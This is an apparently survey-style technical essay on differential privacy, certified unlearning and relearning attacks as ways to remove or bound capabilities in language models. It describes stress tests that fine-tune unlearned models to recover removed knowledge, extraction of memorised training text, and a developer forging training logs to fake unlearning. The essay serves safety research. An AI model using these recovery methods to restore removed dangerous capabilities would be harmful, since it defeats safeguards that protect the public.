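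A useful upper limit must therefore be based on knowledge of how the weights were produced. Gaussian noise of a known size provides that knowledge only if the developer adds it to the weights before release. Achille and colleagues assume noise in order to measure a fixed network, but this noise exists only in the calculation, so it offers no protection against someone who downloads the exact weights.

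## What does differential privacy guarantee about a capability?

Differential privacy limits what the weights can contain by adding random noise during training. The noise hides whether any one record was in the training data. A record might be a document, a short passage or everything one user wrote.

Let M be the training algorithm, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in a single record. Vadhan (2017), in *The Complexity of Differential Privacy*, calls M (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set T of possible results,

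Pr[M(D) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ T] + δ.

The number ε limits how much one record can change the probabilities of the algorithm's outputs. Vadhan gives 0.1 as a typical value, which allows a change by a factor of about 1.105. The number δ is roughly the chance of a catastrophic failure, such as publishing the whole dataset, so it has to be tiny.

Suppose a coin toss decides whether one record dates the founding of the WHO to 1948 or 1949, and no other record mentions the year. If ε is 0.1 and δ is negligible, someone who studies the final weights can guess the toss correctly at most 52.5 per cent of the time. When δ is zero, the condition is also a weight bound, because the weights carry at most ε nats about any one record, even for someone who knows all the others. These limits follow from the noise, so the developer doesn't have to train a reference model to establish them.

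### Clipping and noise

Ordinary training computes a gradient for each example in a batch, meaning the change to the weights that would reduce the error on that example. It then averages the gradients and takes a step. One odd example can have a very large gradient, and calculating the greatest effect it could have on the finished network is infeasible in general, as Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani (2026) note in *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation*. The standard private method, DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), therefore imposes a limit. At each step it does the following:

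1. It draws a random batch of records and computes a separate gradient for each.
2. It shortens any gradient longer than a fixed length C to exactly C. This is called clipping.
3. It adds up the gradients, along with Gaussian noise that has a standard deviation of σC in every direction.
4. It divides the total by the batch size and updates the weights.

One record can change the sum by at most C, and noise of a similar size makes that change hard to detect. The developer then adds up the privacy loss from all the steps. Drawing batches at random lowers this loss because each record misses most of the steps.

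### Why fine-tuning cannot undo the guarantee

Suppose an attacker fine-tunes the released weights, and the result counts as either a success or a failure. For a fixed choice of the attacker's data and random seed, some weights lead to success and others to failure. Let T be the set of weights that lead to success. The definition covers every possible T, so

Pr[success after training on D] ≤ e^ε × Pr[success after training on D′] + δ.

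Averaging over random seeds preserves the inequality. The same argument covers prompts, probes and any other processing of the weights.

The inequality compares the released model with one trained without the record. If an attack recovers the record's content from 2 per cent of models trained without it, then at ε = 0.1 the attack can succeed on at most about 2.2 per cent of models trained with it. The inequality allows an attacker who fine-tunes on the record itself to succeed almost every time, whether or not the model was originally trained on it. But it limits how much the original training can speed up recovery, because it also applies to outcomes such as recovery within 50 updates. At ε = 0.1, having trained on the record can make that outcome at most 1.105 times as likely.

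Golatkar and colleagues describe differential privacy as a much stronger requirement than forgetting, because it protects every record, not just a chosen forget set. Certified unlearning adapts the differential privacy inequality to deletion after training.

### From one document to 5,000

The protection weakens quickly when several records contain the same information. Suppose k documents teach a dangerous technique. Remove them one at a time, which gives a chain of datasets D₀, D₁, …, Dₖ, each differing from the next by one record. With δ = 0, applying the definition at every link gives

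Pr[M(D₀) ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D₁) ∈ T] ≤ … ≤ e^(kε) × Pr[M(Dₖ) ∈ T].

This result is called group privacy. The table applies it at ε = 0.1 to an attack that succeeds 1 per cent of the time on a model trained without any of the k documents.

| Documents removed (k) | Factor e^(kε) | Highest success rate the bound allows |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 10 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 30 | 20 | 20% |
| 50 | 148 | 100% |
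| 5,000 | about 10²¹⁷ | 100% |

At 5,000 documents the factor is e^500, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. When δ is not zero, it also grows, to at most k × e^(kε) × δ. Vadhan's *Errata to the Complexity of Differential Privacy* (2017) corrects several results that had left out the factor k.

A developer could try to restore the guarantee by lowering ε to 0.0002 per document, which brings the factor for 5,000 documents down to e, or about 2.7. But the same limit would then apply to every other set of 5,000 documents, including those that teach harmless subjects, so the model would have difficulty learning anything that appears in only a few thousand documents. If the developer can identify the dangerous documents, leaving them out of training is simpler and needs no noise.

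Differentially private training is supposed to preserve learning that does not depend on any one record, even when what is learned is dangerous. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, give the example of a medical study showing that smoking causes cancer. An insurer may then raise a smoker's premiums, but Dwork and Roth do not count this as a breach of the smoker's privacy, because the study would have reached the same conclusion without that person's record. Similarly, a model that learns a laboratory technique from 5,000 papers would still have learned it if any one paper had been left out.

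A model may learn nothing even when the bound is useless. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-2 on invented facts about the capitals of fictional places, repeating each fact between 1 and 60 times per pass through the data. Without noise, the pretrained model learned facts that appeared once per pass. With noise at ε = 13, it learned none of the invented facts, including those it saw 900 times over 15 passes. If each repetition counts as a record, the group bound for 60 repetitions is e^780, so the noise blocked learning that the theorem did not rule out. It also blocked all the other facts, so noise at this level is not a way to remove a chosen capability and keep the rest.

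### VaultGemma

The technical report *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes a one-billion-parameter language model that Google trained with DP-SGD from the start and whose weights are openly available. The protected record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or word-pieces), with ε at most 2 and δ at most 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. At that ε, someone who starts with even odds and guesses whether a particular sequence was in the training data can be right at most 88 per cent of the time.

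VaultGemma's published values of ε and δ would not by themselves rule out a procedure that publishes one random training record half of the time. As Vadhan points out, such a procedure has a δ of only 1/(2n), where n is the number of records. VaultGemma's training data contain 13 trillion tokens, enough for about 12.7 billion sequences. If each sequence is a record, the procedure's δ is about 4 × 10⁻¹¹, which is below VaultGemma's limit. DP-SGD does not publish records in this way.

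The choice of record matters too. Long documents fill several sequences, and some documents occur up to seven times in the training mixture, with each copy counting separately. For a random string that the rest of the data does nothing to predict, the group bound at VaultGemma's settings comes almost entirely from the δ term:

δ × (e^(2k) − 1) / (e² − 1).

If the string occurs in five sequences, the chance that the model learns to reproduce it is at most about one in 2.6 million. At 12 sequences the limit is 46 per cent, and at 13 there is no limit, so the guarantee covers few capabilities, because most capabilities depend on more text than that.

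A rough calculation suggests why widely shared information gets through. VaultGemma's training took 100,000 steps, with about 518,000 sequences per batch and noise of 0.61C. Each sequence therefore took part in about four steps and could push the weights in a given direction by at most about 4C in total. The noise in that direction added up to about

0.61C × √100,000 ≈ 194C.

This noise hides the contribution of one sequence, but 5,000 sequences that all push the same way can contribute about 20,000C, or 100 times the noise. This calculation is simplified, since the useful direction changes from step to step in real training, but its conclusion agrees with Google's own announcement of the model. Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in *VaultGemma* that the model essentially does not know a fact that occurs in a single sequence, but can generally supply one that many sequences contain.

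The noise also made the model worse. The table gives percentage scores for VaultGemma, the non-private Gemma 3 of the same size, and GPT-2 (2019).

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not reported |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

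Compared with Gemma 3, VaultGemma lost most on TriviaQA, which depends on individual facts, and least on SocialIQA, which covers social situations. This fits the idea that noise suppresses rare details more than general patterns, but the comparison is imperfect. Guessing scores 33 per cent on SocialIQA, which has three options per question, and almost nothing on TriviaQA. Gemma 3 is also a later model with different training data, so privacy does not account for the whole gap.

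Ramesh and colleagues asked the models to write Wikipedia articles about AI products and related topics, then checked the claims against the real articles. The real articles supported 43.2 per cent of VaultGemma's claims, compared with 51.9 per cent for Gemma 3 and 27.7 per cent for GPT-2, which predates most of the topics. Private training therefore reduced what VaultGemma could say about these topics but did not prevent it from learning about them.

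### Memorised text that occurs many times

To test for memorisation, Google gave VaultGemma the first 50 tokens from each of about a million samples of training text and checked whether it produced the next 50. Google found no exact matches, and no near matches with up to 10 per cent of the text changed. The older Gemma models all showed some memorisation.

A uniform sample consists mostly of text that occurs rarely, where the guarantee is strongest. In *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model*, Diwan, Wang and Alabi instead tested 14,460 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of training text. VaultGemma completed 7.6 per cent of them exactly, compared with 10.9 per cent for Gemma 2 2B, which has a similar training recipe but twice as many parameters. With five attempts per passage, the figures rose to 9.8 and 13.6 per cent.

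Diwan and colleagues did not have VaultGemma's training data, so they could not count how often each passage occurred there. They also had no reference model to show how many passages a model could complete without having seen them. But one of the completions was the second half of a SHA-1 hash, a string of apparently random digits that a model can hardly guess. By the formula above, the model is very unlikely to have learned it from only five sequences, so the hash probably occurred in many more. The two memorisation tests are therefore compatible, and neither contradicts the guarantee. The second test is more relevant to a developer who wants to know about a capability, because the knowledge behind a capability also tends to recur.

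### Protecting the answers instead of the weights

DP-SGD protects against someone who holds the weights, which is more than a provider needs if users can only send queries. The alternative is private prediction, which adds randomness when the model answers. An early method, PATE (Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles), divides the private data into separate parts and trains a "teacher" model on each. The teachers vote on every query, and PATE adds noise to the vote counts before returning the winner. One record can influence only one teacher, so it can change only one vote per query.

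The teachers have no such protection. *On the Protection of Private Information in Machine Learning Systems* (2017) warns that exposing their internals could compromise privacy. PATE therefore uses their noisy answers to train a "student" model on other data. The student learns only from those answers, so the guarantee also covers its weights and the developer can release it. *Differentially Private Natural Language Models* (2023) notes that without a student, the developer cannot release the private model, and every query uses up some of the privacy budget, the total ε that the provider allows.

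Text generation uses up the privacy budget quickly because every token is a new prediction. The vocabulary is so large that adding noise to every possible vote does a lot of damage, according to *Adaptively Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024). An earlier method, PMixED, from *Differentially Private Next-Token Prediction of Large Language Models* (2024), avoids this by using a public model. It moves each private model's word probabilities towards the public model's until they are close enough, averages the results and draws the next token. The more tokens a fixed budget has to cover, the closer the answers must stay to the public model's. In tests by Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani with a small GPT-2, PMixED kept at most 56 per cent of the benefit of the private data, and only 1 to 3 per cent when the budget had to cover a million tokens.

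Their own method kept 98 per cent, but with a different guarantee. They assign the private records to 128 overlapping sets, each record appearing in exactly half of them, and train a small add-on to the public model for each set. The secret is which of the 128 sets is the real one. Each token reveals at most 2⁻³² nats about this choice, so a million tokens reveal at most 0.00023 nats. By Pinsker's inequality, someone trying to tell whether a record was in the real set is right at most

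1/2 + √(0.00023 / 2) ≈ 51.1 per cent

of the time.

Yet the system could still output private text. Mirzadehsarcheshmeh and Khandani made some of the add-ons memorise a test string. At a budget where an attacker could learn almost nothing about whether the real set contained the string, the system still produced it, about equally often whether or not the real add-on had memorised it. The output therefore reveals the string, but almost nothing about which set is real. An output bound has to cover the content the developer wants to protect, because the model can reveal that content in full even when the bound on a different secret is tiny.

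Like PATE's teachers, the add-ons themselves have no protection, because the developer trains them without any noise.

### Near access-freeness

Copyright has led to a similar guarantee for outputs. Vyas, Kakade and Barak proposed near access-freeness in 2023 as a way to show that a model would not copy protected works. For each copyrighted work c, it compares the model with a "safe" model trained without access to c. The model is k-near access-free if, for every such work, every prompt x and every output y,

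p(y | x) ≤ 2^k × safe(y | x).

If the safe model would produce a given page by chance once in 10³⁰ attempts, and k is 10, the real model produces it at most about once in 10²⁷.

In *Blameless Users in a Clean Room*, Cohen (2025) proves that a model can meet this condition and still let a user copy its training data word for word. The condition limits each answer separately, so a user can combine the little that each one reveals. For example, suppose the safe model answers every prompt with 0 or 1, each with probability one half. At k = 1, the real model may double the probability of either answer, so it can always answer prompt number i with the i-th binary digit of its training data. A user who works through the prompts in order obtains the entire dataset. Lowering k slows the copying but doesn't prevent it. At k = 0.1, the model can give the right digit 53.6 per cent of the time, and a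 user can identify that digit with 99 per cent confidence by repeating the prompt about 1,000 times.

Cohen's other counterexample needs only one prompt. The main algorithm for achieving near access-freeness combines two models trained on separate parts of the data. Its value of k depends on how much the two models disagree about a given prompt, and has no limit if they disagree completely. Cohen constructs a training method that makes the combined model reproduce a whole work when the prompt describes only the work's ideas, which copyright does not protect. Near access-freeness therefore does not guarantee protection against repeated prompts or prompts based on the training data, though Cohen accepts that it may still be useful in many ordinary settings.

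Differential privacy does better here because it covers everything a user can do with the model. Cohen proves that private training limits the risk of accidental copying if no protected work, including its adaptations, contributes to more than one record. The limit is roughly

e^ε × N × β,

where N is the number of copyrighted works behind the training data, and β is the chance that the user would have copied a work even if the model had never had access to it. With ε = 5 and 200,000 works, keeping the risk below one in ten requires β to be about 3 × 10⁻⁹. A developer might be able to remove duplicates of a novel to meet the one-record condition. For a skill such as programming, which a model learns from countless different examples, there is no equivalent way to confine it to one record.

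## What does certified unlearning certify?

Differential privacy has to protect every record during training, because nobody knows yet which ones someone will want removed. Certified unlearning deals with removal afterwards. The developer trains a model, receives a forget set, and then changes the weights so that they could almost as easily have come from training without it. "Almost as easily" has the same meaning as in differential privacy. For every set T of possible weights,

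Pr[unlearned weights ∈ T] ≤ e^ε × Pr[reference weights ∈ T] + δ,

and the same inequality must hold with the two models exchanged.

Certified unlearning is a weaker requirement than differential privacy. *Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training examples and labels a new example by finding the most similar stored one. The classifier isn't private at all, but deleting a stored example removes it perfectly, with ε = 0.

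The inequality covers the forget set as a whole, so ε does not have to be multiplied by the number of documents in it. When δ is zero, the inequality also implies that, for someone who already has the retain set, the weights contain at most ε nats of information about the entire forget set. At ε = 0.5, that limit is 0.5 nats (0.72 bits), while the bounds that Golatkar and colleagues calculated for small image networks were thousands of nats.

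*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) compares the unlearned model with a retrained model that has gone through the same unlearning procedure, including any noise, rather than with an ordinary retrained model. The developer never has to produce this reference model, since it is used only in the proof. But this definition allows a procedure that sets every weight to zero, so a certificate means little without an accuracy figure.

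### What an attacker can still do

As with differential privacy, the inequality covers any attack that starts from the weights, including fine-tuning. If an attack succeeds on 5 per cent of reference models, then at ε = 0.5 and negligible δ it succeeds on the unlearned model with probability at most

e^0.5 × 5% ≈ 8.2%.

At ε = 1 the limit is 13.6 per cent, and at ε = 3 it reaches 100 per cent and rules nothing out.

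The certificate therefore limits how much faster the unlearned model recovers under fine-tuning than the reference model does. The same inequality also limits how much more often the unlearned model fails to recover. Suppose the reference model reaches a target score within 50 updates in 90 per cent of runs and fails in the other 10 per cent. At ε = 0.5, the unlearned model then fails in at most 16.5 per cent of runs, so the certificate guarantees that an attacker can retrain it to that score within 50 updates at least 83.5 per cent of the time.

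Certified unlearning therefore protects against relearning only as well as the reference model does. A method that made relearning much slower than it is for a model never trained on the data would violate the definition, at least for small ε.

### A Newton step plus noise

Guo and colleagues' method is for linear classifiers, which add up the features of an input with a weight for each. With a suitable training loss and a penalty λ on large weights, the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction and has a single lowest point. Deleting examples moves that point, and a Newton step estimates where it has gone:

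new weights = old weights + H⁻¹Δ,

where H is the curvature of the loss on the remaining data and Δ is the deleted examples' contribution to the slope.

Unless the loss is quadratic, the step only brings the weights close to the retrained ones, and the remaining difference can reveal the removed data. Guo and colleagues describe a regression in which each training example affects its own weight. Without that example, the weight would be exactly zero, so a weight of 0.001 after removal shows that the example was in the training data.

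To hide the remaining error, they add a random linear term to the loss when they first train the model, which shifts the lowest point by an unknown amount. Each deletion then uses up part of a fixed error budget, and when the budget runs out the developer has to retrain. For logistic regression on n examples, the worst-case slope left over after deleting m of them in one step is

m² / (λ²(n − m)).

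The effect of deleting one example from a million is easy to hide, but deleting 100,000 at once makes this worst-case bound about 11 billion times larger. Guo and colleagues also calculate a bound for each actual deletion, which was several orders of magnitude lower in their tests.

In their largest test, the classifier sorted a million photographs of scenes into ten categories. At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁴ it could handle more than 10,000 deletions, or about 1 per cent of the data, before it needed retraining. Accuracy fell from 88.6 to 83.3 per cent. Each deletion took half a second, compared with two minutes for retraining.

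However, the classifier's features came from a network that others had trained on a billion Instagram images, and the certificate did not cover that network. In a second test, a linear classifier judged film reviews using features from the language model RoBERTa, which the certificate also did not cover. The developer could certify that the classifier had forgotten a review, but RoBERTa retained everything it had learned in pretraining.

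Sekhari, Acharya, Kamath and Suresh developed the theory further in 2021. *Tight Bounds for Machine Unlearning via Differential Privacy* (Huang and Canonne, 2023) describes the main question of that work as how many examples a model can unlearn without losing accuracy, a number Sekhari et al. call the deletion capacity. Their method also takes a Newton step and adds noise. According to *The Utility and Complexity of in- and out-of-Distribution Machine Unlearning* (2024), the method's memory use grows with the square of d, the number of weights, and its guaranteed deletion capacity shrinks as 1/d^(1/4). A model with a billion weights would need a curvature matrix with 10¹⁸ entries, or about two million terabytes at two bytes each.

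Certified removal is harder in large models even when there is enough memory. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) finds that one Newton step is not enough in high dimensions, even for a single deletion, because the noise that hides the error also damages the rest of the model. A second step greatly reduces the noise needed. Ignoring constant factors, the noise for m deletions from n examples has to scale with √(m³/n) after one step and with m³/n after two. For 10 deletions from a million examples, these values are about 0.03 and 0.001. Both are small only while m stays well below the cube root of n, which is 100 in this example.

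*A Robust Certified Machine Unlearning Method Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examines how Newton-based certificates fail when the forget set is not a random sample, since removing it then changes the distribution of the data. A forget set for a dangerous capability is a particularly bad case because documents about one dangerous subject are far from a random sample.

### Fine-tuning with noise

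Koloskova and colleagues' method makes no assumptions about the loss, so it applies to deep networks. In its main version it works as follows:

1. It scales the trained weights down, if necessary, so that the weight vector has length at most C₀.
2. At each step it computes a gradient on the retain set and clips it to length C₁. It then updates the weights, shrinks them towards zero and adds Gaussian noise.
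3. Once it has added enough noise for the chosen ε and δ, it fine-tunes on the retain set in the normal way.

The guarantee follows from comparing two runs of the procedure, one from the original model and one from a retrained model. After the first step, the two sets of weights are at most 2C₀ apart. Both runs then train on the same data, and each round of noise makes their weights harder to tell apart. The last stage can't weaken the guarantee because it never uses the forget set.

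The experiments used a network with about 4,000 parameters for handwritten digits and one with 20,000 for CIFAR-10. Each had to forget a random 10 per cent of its training data, at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁵. The table shows how many passes through the data the CIFAR-10 network needed to reach a given accuracy.

| Accuracy | Retraining | Noise added once, then fine-tuning | Noisy fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
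| 30% | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| 40% | 18 | 12 | 10 |
| 50% | 30 | 25 | 23 |

Fifty per cent is a poor score on CIFAR-10, and the advantage over retraining was already shrinking at that point. Koloskova and colleagues also tested applying unlearning only to a three-layer classifier on top of a fixed, publicly pretrained network. The classifier reached 60 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, after 32 passes, compared with 34 for retraining. A version trained with DP-SGD never got above 20 per cent, even with the much weaker guarantee of ε = 50.

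Koloskova and colleagues think the method is fast because useful information from the original model survives the noise. Their published settings for one CIFAR-10 run make this hard to believe. Each of the 30 noisy steps halves the weights, which divides the original values by about a billion in total. Each step also adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every weight. Over 20,000 weights, that noise has a total length of about 35, while a clipped gradient can move the weights by at most 0.1. The final stage therefore starts from nearly random weights, and it may be fast simply because they are a good starting point.

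### Why a guarantee for every starting point is too strong

Dolgova and Stich (2026), in *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, argue that this problem is more fundamental than one choice of settings. The proof for noisy fine-tuning uses only one fact about the original model, that its weights have length at most C₀. The guarantee therefore holds for any two starting points within that bound, including a network with random weights.

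Suppose that T steps of the procedure, starting from the trained model, miss a target accuracy 10 per cent of the time. At ε = 0.5 and negligible δ, T steps from random weights must then miss it at most 16.5 per cent of the time. Running the procedure from random weights on the retain set is a way of retraining, so retraining can also be done in T steps. Unlearning therefore cannot be both useful and faster than the fastest way to retrain.

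Dolgova and Stich acknowledge some gaps in the argument. It assumes that the number of steps is fixed in advance and that reaching the target 83.5 per cent of the time takes about as long as reaching it 90 per cent of the time. At large ε the two success rates can be far apart. Dolgova and Stich call the result a structural tension, not a strict impossibility. The result is also compatible with the savings in the table, since noisy fine-tuning can beat one way of retraining without beating every way.

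The noise did more damage in larger networks. Dolgova and Stich ran noisy fine-tuning on ViT-Tiny, a small image transformer. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 88 per cent to below 20 per cent and had not recovered after 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning. They also prove that, within this kind of analysis, the noise per weight cannot go below a certain level, however many steps the developer takes.

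### Finding out how far away the reference model is

A developer can use less noise if the original and reference models are known to be close. Dolgova and Stich measure this distance by training ten pairs of models from the same random seeds, with one model in each pair trained on the full data and the other on data where retained examples replace the forget set. They base the noise on a conservative estimate of the distance. They also add noise to only one block of weights at a time, which disturbs the network less at each step.

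With these changes, a network made to unlearn one whole class of CIFAR-10 images scored 83.4 per cent on test images, compared with 86.1 for a retrained network. Unlearning took less than a minute and retraining 46 minutes, though the ten training pairs would take far longer than either. Dolgova and Stich suggest reusing the estimate for similar deletions.

The certificate now depends on that estimate, and ten pairs are weak evidence for it. Even if all ten gaps fall below the chosen limit, the developer can be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than 26 per cent of future gaps will exceed it. A δ of 10⁻⁵ is hard to trust when the assumption behind it could fail about a quarter of the time.

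Strong convexity makes it possible to prove a limit on the distance instead. In *Variance-Reduced (ε,δ)-Unlearning using Forget Set Gradients*, Van Waerebeke, Lorenzi and colleagues (2026) start from the minimum of the original loss, where the gradients on the forget and retain sets cancel out. They use the forget set's gradient to correct each noisy estimate of the retain set's gradient, and so reach the new minimum sooner. They prove that when the developer needs very low error, this beats every certified method that uses only gradients and ignores the forget set. Under the same conditions, those methods are slower than retraining. But the proof depends on starting at the minimum, and a deep network generally has no single minimum.

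A developer may also have lost the original training data, or never had it. *A Certified Unlearning Approach without Access to Source Data* (Basaran, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar surrogate dataset instead. The method estimates the curvature from the surrogate data, takes a Newton step, and adds more noise the more the two datasets differ. When it was used to remove 10 per cent of the training data from linear classifiers on CIFAR-10, their test accuracy was within half a percentage point of that of retrained classifiers.

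The proof assumes strong convexity and an exact figure for the difference between the datasets. Nobody can measure that difference without the original data, so Basaran and colleagues estimate it from the model, using artificial samples to which the model assigns high probability. They say the resulting guarantee may be weaker. If the estimate is too low, the method adds too little noise, and the developer cannot tell. *Why Forget-Only Unlearning Needs Memorization* concludes that the alternative, a model that can delete anything using only the forget set, may have to store more about its training data than an ordinary model does.

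### When the retained data teach the same thing

Even at ε = 0, the unlearned model can still do whatever the reference model can do. In one of Basaran and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the retrained classifier correctly classified 76.0 per cent of the forgotten images and 77.8 per cent of the retained ones. The forgotten images were a random tenth of the data, so the classifier could learn what cats and lorries look like from the other nine tenths. Across three versions of this test, the retrained classifier needed between 2 and 14 training iterations to regain its original performance on the forgotten images.

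Relearning takes longer when a whole class has been deleted than when random images have. Using a more complex network, Basaran and colleagues found that their unlearned model took 54 iterations to relearn a random tenth of the images and 132 to relearn a deleted class. The retrained network used as a reference took 142 for the class, so the two models were about equally slow to learn it, as one would expect from a certificate.

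In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, Marosi and Antal (2026) measured how much of a skill in language models and similar networks comes from other training data. They trained models on chess games in which no check occurs. At the first check of a new game, these models ranked the move actually played above all other legal replies 65 to 68 per cent of the time, compared with 68 to 71 per cent for models trained on ordinary games.

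A related model was trained on games containing checks, but never to predict the replies. It gave about half its probability to moves that ignored the check. When Marosi and Antal then trained models of this kind on the replies, the models reached the target level with less than 1 per cent of the data that a new model needed, or 3 to 7.5 per cent counting the steps that restart the training process. An equally difficult rule with scrambled moves took 2.4 to 16 times as much data to learn as the real one, so the models were not just fast learners in general but had already learned most of what a reply to check requires.

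These chess models had seen the replies as text, so they are not perfect reference models. But a seven-billion-parameter language model showed the same pattern after training on text from which Marosi and Antal had filtered nearly all of the programming language Rust. The better a model was at everything else, the less data it needed to regain the missing skill. A perfect certificate that a dangerous capability has been removed might therefore be worth less for a strong model than for a weak one.

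### The certificate belongs to the procedure

Thudi and colleagues showed that training with or without the forget set can produce the same weights, so an auditor cannot confirm a certificate by examining the weights.

Training records do not prove that data was unlearned either. Thudi and colleagues consider a developer who logs every batch of data and saves the weights at regular intervals. An auditor can repeat the training steps and check that they reproduce the logged weights, allowing for small rounding differences between computers. But a dishonest developer can take the log of the original training run and, with enough random tries, replace the batches that contain the forgotten data with other batches that produce nearly the same updates without it. The altered log passes the check, so the developer can claim to have unlearned the data even though the weights have not changed.

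Thudi and colleagues therefore suggest verifiable computation, which produces evidence that a program ran as specified. For certified unlearning, this evidence would have to cover the random noise too. Suppose one run in 1,000 leaves a dangerous ability largely intact. A developer who does 1,000 runs and releases the most capable model has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one such run. Every run followed the certified procedure, but the certificate does not apply to a model chosen in this way.

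### How far this is from a language model

The proof for noisy fine-tuning does not exclude pretrained language models, but the noise could badly damage them. With the same noise per weight, the total disturbance grows with the square root of the number of weights, so it would be about 15 times as large for a billion-parameter model as for the 4.4-million-parameter digit classifier that Dolgova and Stich tested. By their argument about starting points, a version of the method that worked for any initial weights would also have to turn a random network into a good language model in the same number of steps, which would amount to repeating pretraining.

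Using less noise would require a limit on the distance between the original model and one pretrained without the forget set. Measuring that distance as Dolgova and Stich do would mean pretraining several pairs of models. The survey *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) says that formal guarantees are still elusive for large networks, and another survey, *SoK* (2026), treats certified unlearning for large deep models as an unsolved problem.

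Most unlearning of language models therefore comes with no certificate, even when it uses the same mathematics. *Gauss-Newton Unlearning for the LLM Era* (McKinney, Thudi and colleagues, 2026) adapts the Newton step to language models by approximating the curvature matrix. The method, K-FADE, lowers scores on WMDP with little damage to other abilities, and its answers on TOFU come close to those of a retrained model. But the theory behind the step assumes a linear model that has finished training. McKinney and colleagues do not know how large an error this causes in a neural network, so they cannot calculate how much noise would hide it and offer no guarantee.

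Fine-tuning on various datasets weakened K-FADE's effect, but applying the stored update again often restored it. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers could therefore repeat the unlearning after each customer's training run, but someone who has downloaded the weights can skip that step.

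## What have relearning experiments recovered?

A developer without a certificate can still attack the unlearned model and test which capabilities return. The clearest evidence comes from Deeb and Roger, whose attacker trains the model on some of the removed facts while the test covers others, so the attack does not teach the model the answers.

### Training on some facts and testing on others

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B, an open model with eight billion parameters, and four sets of multiple-choice questions. Three sets test facts the model learned in pretraining: the years of major 20th-century events, topics from MMLU (a broad test of academic knowledge), and the filtered WMDP questions. The fourth asks for the birth years of invented people. Deeb and Roger generated these facts at random, fine-tuned the model on them, and then made it unlearn them.

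Each set had five parts of 157 questions. The model unlearned all five, the attacker fine-tuned it on four of them (628 questions), and the test used the fifth. The unlearning methods were gradient difference, RMU and training on wrong answers, each at a strength that cost the model at most 5 per cent of its accuracy on retained knowledge. The main measure is

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after the attack / original model's accuracy after the same attack.

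For facts learned in pretraining, every method had a recovery rate of at least 88 per cent. This rate overstates the share of facts that survived, because guessing also earns points. If the original model scores 70 per cent, a recovery rate of 88 per cent corresponds to a score of 61.6 per cent, while a model that only guesses would score 25 per cent and have a recovery rate of 36 per cent. Measured from the guessing level, the unlearned model in this example has regained about 81 per cent of the original's advantage. Stronger unlearning did little to reduce recovery. On the event years, accuracy after the attack remained high even when RMU was strong enough to cut accuracy on retained knowledge to 25 per cent.

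To test independence, Deeb and Roger ran the same attack on a model that had never been trained on the invented birth years. Its best score was 31.2 per cent, though luck probably explains some of the excess over 25 per cent because this was the best of several attempts. Running the same control on the pretrained facts would require pretraining a model without them, so independence there depends on how carefully the researchers chose the questions.

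RMU still had a high recovery rate on the invented birth years, but the rates for gradient difference and wrong-answer training were below 35 per cent. If the original model answered nearly every question correctly, that is close to what the control would score, so the attack found little sign of the facts. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes only superficial changes, which are easy to reverse. They tested only one dataset of this kind, but models also learn TOFU's invented authors through fine-tuning, so a method that does well on TOFU may do much worse on knowledge from pretraining.

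The attack might also have failed because the facts were still in the model but well hidden. To test this, Deeb and Roger built a model in which they knew where the facts were. They taught it birth years by training only the first half of its layers, until it scored 98 per cent, and then made it unlearn some of those years by training only the second half. The first half could not have lost anything, yet accuracy on the forget set fell to 35 per cent. The attack raised that accuracy to 83 per cent.

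The attack can recover hidden knowledge when the model hides it in this way. Deeb and Roger expect it might fail if a model hid each fact in a different place, because recovering one fact would not help recover the others. A high score after the attack is therefore strong evidence that knowledge remained, but a low score shows only that this attack did not recover any.

### When the attack supplies the answers

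Most relearning experiments do not separate the facts so carefully. Golatkar and colleagues counted how many training steps their image networks needed to relearn the forget set. In 2024, Hu and colleagues and Łucki and colleagues applied small fine-tuning attacks to language models. Hu's group found that even harmless training data could bring removed knowledge back. Che and colleagues reported in 2025 that as few as 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo leading unlearning methods.

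We can't conclude much from the sixteen steps without a comparison, even though that seems like too few to teach a model much biology. Deeb and Roger point out that earlier work on relearning time had no reliable baseline for distinguishing hidden knowledge from removed knowledge.

In *BLADE* (2026), a language model graded the unlearned model's answers before any attack and found almost no trace of the removed TOFU facts. One pass of fine-tuning over the forget set then weakened the unlearning, both for the paper's own method and for a competing one, PDU. But the forget set contains the answers, so training on it would teach something to almost any model. This result alone therefore cannot show whether either method had left the facts in the weights.

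*De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) fine-tuned several unlearned versions of Llama 2 on the TOFU forget set and did the same to a retrained model as a reference. Models unlearned with gradient ascent (reversed training) or NPO recovered the answers quickly. The paper's own method, DareU, resisted relearning better than these but not as well as the retrained model. Because every model saw the same answers, the unlearned ones probably relearned faster because they still had some of the knowledge. This isn't proof, since two models can also differ in how fast they learn anything.

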